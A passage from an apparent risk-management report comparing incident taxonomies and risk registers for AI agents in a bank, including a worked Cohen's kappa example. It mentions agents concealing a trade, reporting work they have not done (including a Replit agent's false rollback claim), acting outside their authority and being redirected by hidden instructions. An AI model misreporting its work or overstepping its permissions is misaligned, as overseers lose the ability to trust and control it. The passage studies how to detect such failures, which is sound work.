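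| Basel | External fraud | Depends on whose loss it is | Execution, or business disruption | Clients, products and business practices | Execution |

The Binance theft is well above the $1 billion threshold in SB 53, but people directed it, and the published accounts don't show that the AI tool contributed much. The OpenAI intrusion is the hardest event to place in the Basel table. It looked like external fraud to Hugging Face, but no person at OpenAI meant to defraud anyone, and OpenAI might have called its own costs a system misoperation. The concealed trade matches the Basel table exactly, because the table's third level lists insider trading for the firm's own account. But a loss database wouldn't record the trade if it made a profit.

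### Four tests for a scheme

A useful scheme should have a place for each event, and preferably only one. It should also suggest something to measure before any money is lost, and name an owner:

| Scheme | A place for all five? | Only one place? | A measure before any loss? | An owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT repository | Yes | No | No | No |
| GovTech | Nearly | Mostly | Not required | Not required |
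| Cause, event and impact | Yes, with suitable internal rules | Yes, for the main event | Only if the bank adds one | Yes, divided by layer |
| STPA | Yes | No | Yes, from each unsafe command | Usually, whoever gives the command |
| Reliability Profile | No | No | Yes | Yes, by name |
| SB 53 | No | Not applicable | No | The developer must report |
| OWASP | Yes | No | No | No |
| Basel | Only if there is a loss | No | No | No |

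Most of the schemes have room for most of the events, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who have to sort an event will usually find a category for it. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorted 133 incidents into nine domains and reports that every one fitted, which could reflect good categories or flexible sorting. None of the nine domains is for an agent that pursues its own goal. The nearest is "unreliable outputs", which covers invented facts and faulty logic, and the late payments involve neither.

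The OWASP list would put an agent that pays invoices late under its broad heading for rogue agents, along with one that hides a trade. The two failures need different responses. If an agent hides a trade, someone needs to compare its reports with other records, while an agent that pays late needs new training or a different rule for choosing invoices.

STPA and the Reliability Profiles do best on early measures because both start from what an agent should do. Once the bank has written that every valid invoice must be paid by its due date, it can count the invoices that aren't. The lists of causes and threats only help the bank think of things that might go wrong, so it still has to decide what to count.

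Some harms don't have a single event that anyone could classify. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, three researchers at the bank Santander's AI lab, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), describe how several agents can each pass their own checks and still do harm together. Suppose lending agents reduce an applicant's score when the estimate is uncertain:

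score = estimate − caution × uncertainty

In an invented example, two applicants each have an estimate of 70, and the agents' caution is 1. The uncertainty is 3 for the applicant with a long credit history and 8 for the one with a short history, so their scores are 67 and 62. If the cut-off is 65, only the first gets the loan. Each agent treats equal scores equally and passes its check, but the bank turns down far more people with short histories than equally good borrowers with long ones.

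No single refusal is an incident, so nobody would log anything. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues list six ways such a gap can arise. In one, agents combine individually valid permissions into a chain of actions that nobody authorised. In another, no owner can answer for the joint result. To find such harms, a bank has to compare outcomes across all its agents, and none of the eight schemes provides that comparison by itself.

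### Two registers for one payments agent

The sample register in the first section had only one row for the payments agent. A more careful security team might write the register below, in which the chief information security officer owns every row. The thresholds in both registers are invented.

| Risk | Controls | Measure | Threshold (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction redirects a payment | Filter incoming documents; confirm new bank details by phone | Suspicious instructions blocked per week | More than 5 |
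| Someone steals the agent's credentials | Credentials that expire quickly; log-in alerts | Log-ins from unknown systems | Any |
| Supplier data is changed or deleted without permission | Narrow permissions; backups | Refused attempts per week | More than 10 |
| The agent is unavailable | Standby system | Hours of outage per month | More than 4 |

This is a decent register. It has measures that can change before a loss occurs, and the phone call would protect the bank even if the agent changed a supplier's details by mistake. But none of the rows would reveal that the agent pays small suppliers late or reports work it hasn't done.

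The other register records cause, event and impact. It keeps the attacks, but lists them among the causes:

| Event | Possible causes | Impact | Owner of the event | Measure before any loss | Threshold (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the wrong amount, or pays twice | Misread invoice; duplicate record; hidden instruction | Lost money; staff time | Head of payments | Errors that approvers catch, per 1,000 payments | More than 2 |
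| The agent pays late | Preference for large invoices; missing data; outage | Harm to suppliers; late fees | Head of payments | Difference between large and small invoices in the share paid on time | More than 5 percentage points |
| The agent reports work it hasn't done | A target based on closed items; lost connection; misread records | Managers act on false information | Financial controller | False statements in a weekly sample of 100 | Any |
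| The agent acts outside its authority | Permissions that are too broad; stolen credentials; hidden instruction; a way round a block | Lost data; stolen money | Head of payments | Attempts that software blocks per week | More than 3 |

The security chief and the engineers would own the relevant causes. Suppose the agent pays 96 per cent of large invoices on time but only 83 per cent of small ones. The head of payments would have to investigate this 13-point difference even if no supplier had complained and the cyber register showed nothing unusual.

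The category would allow the bank to add that measure to the cyber register. But the security chief would then be responsible for whether a stationery supplier is paid on time, even though the head of payments already has the due dates. The security chief would probably struggle to explain why this was a security matter.

The longer register isn't better in every situation. If a hidden instruction makes the agent send money to a criminal, someone needs to stop it within minutes, and the head of payments may be asleep. The security team should have the authority to stop the agent even though it doesn't own the event. The measures can also be misleading. A low number of errors caught may mean that the agent makes few mistakes or that the approvers have stopped looking, and the bank would need to plant errors to find out which.

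### Would two people choose the same category?

If one clerk puts the late payments under "conflicting goals" and another puts them under "lack of robustness", the bank's totals will depend on which clerk classified them. Little evidence shows how often this would happen with the newer schemes. Huwyler reports no test with a second person. Politano gives written rules for borderline cases but reports no trial of them. Hsu and colleagues plan to have different people classify the same agents, and will count the shared vocabulary as a success if two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. They list consistency between reviewers as an open question and had no results in September.

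Such a test needs to allow for agreement by chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Huwyler's incidents show why this matters, because 61 per cent went under "misuse" and 27 per cent under "unreliable outputs". Two people who used the categories in those proportions but assigned them at random would still agree on about 45 per cent of cases. If they actually agreed on 80 per cent, kappa would be

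(0.80 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.64

which is respectable but less impressive than 80 per cent sounds. Even this figure could hide a problem, since people might agree on nearly all the deepfakes and disagree on most of the agents. A bank should look at the rare categories separately.

The bank could run a small trial at little cost. Someone in security and someone in payments would each sort the same 50 past incidents, then discuss the ones they sorted differently. These discussions may be more useful than the score, because they show which definitions need a clearer rule.

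### The cost of recording more

GovTech's register documents 46 risks. If the invented bank copied all of them for each of its 12 agents, it would have 552 rows to keep up to date. GovTech advises organisations to drop combinations that make no sense and to keep only risks that research or real cases support. The bank could also write one set of rows for the shared model and add only the risks specific to each agent. Even so, a long list takes time away from other risks and can make remote dangers seem more likely, as it did for people planning searches for missing persons.

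Double counting is easier to control but easy to overlook in a chart. Suppose the bank has 100 incidents. An attacker was involved in 40, permissions were too broad in 70, and 25 had both causes. A chart by cause would add up to at least 110. Under Politano's rule of one main event, a chart by event would add up to 100. But that chart might omit false statements, such as the Replit agent's about the rollback, when the same incident included a more visible event, so the bank would need a separate yes-or-no field for them.

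Staff often don't know the cause when they first log an incident. Hugging Face initially knew only that an AI agent had broken in, and a clerk who had to name the culprit that day would reasonably have chosen a human attacker. Time to investigate doesn't always help if the description is vague. Slattery and colleagues coded risks as the original documents presented them, and had to use "other" for the entity in 20 per cent of cases, the timing in 25 per cent and the intent in 31 per cent. These were general descriptions of risks, not incidents, so a bank's figures could be quite different.

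A bank can deal with this by logging the event and its impact on the first day, marking the cause as "unknown", and setting a date to revisit it. When the cause changes, the bank should keep the earlier entry so that readers can see what staff believed when they chose their response. Someone also has to check how many causes are still unknown after, say, three months. If most are, the bank should probably spend less on categories and more on investigators.
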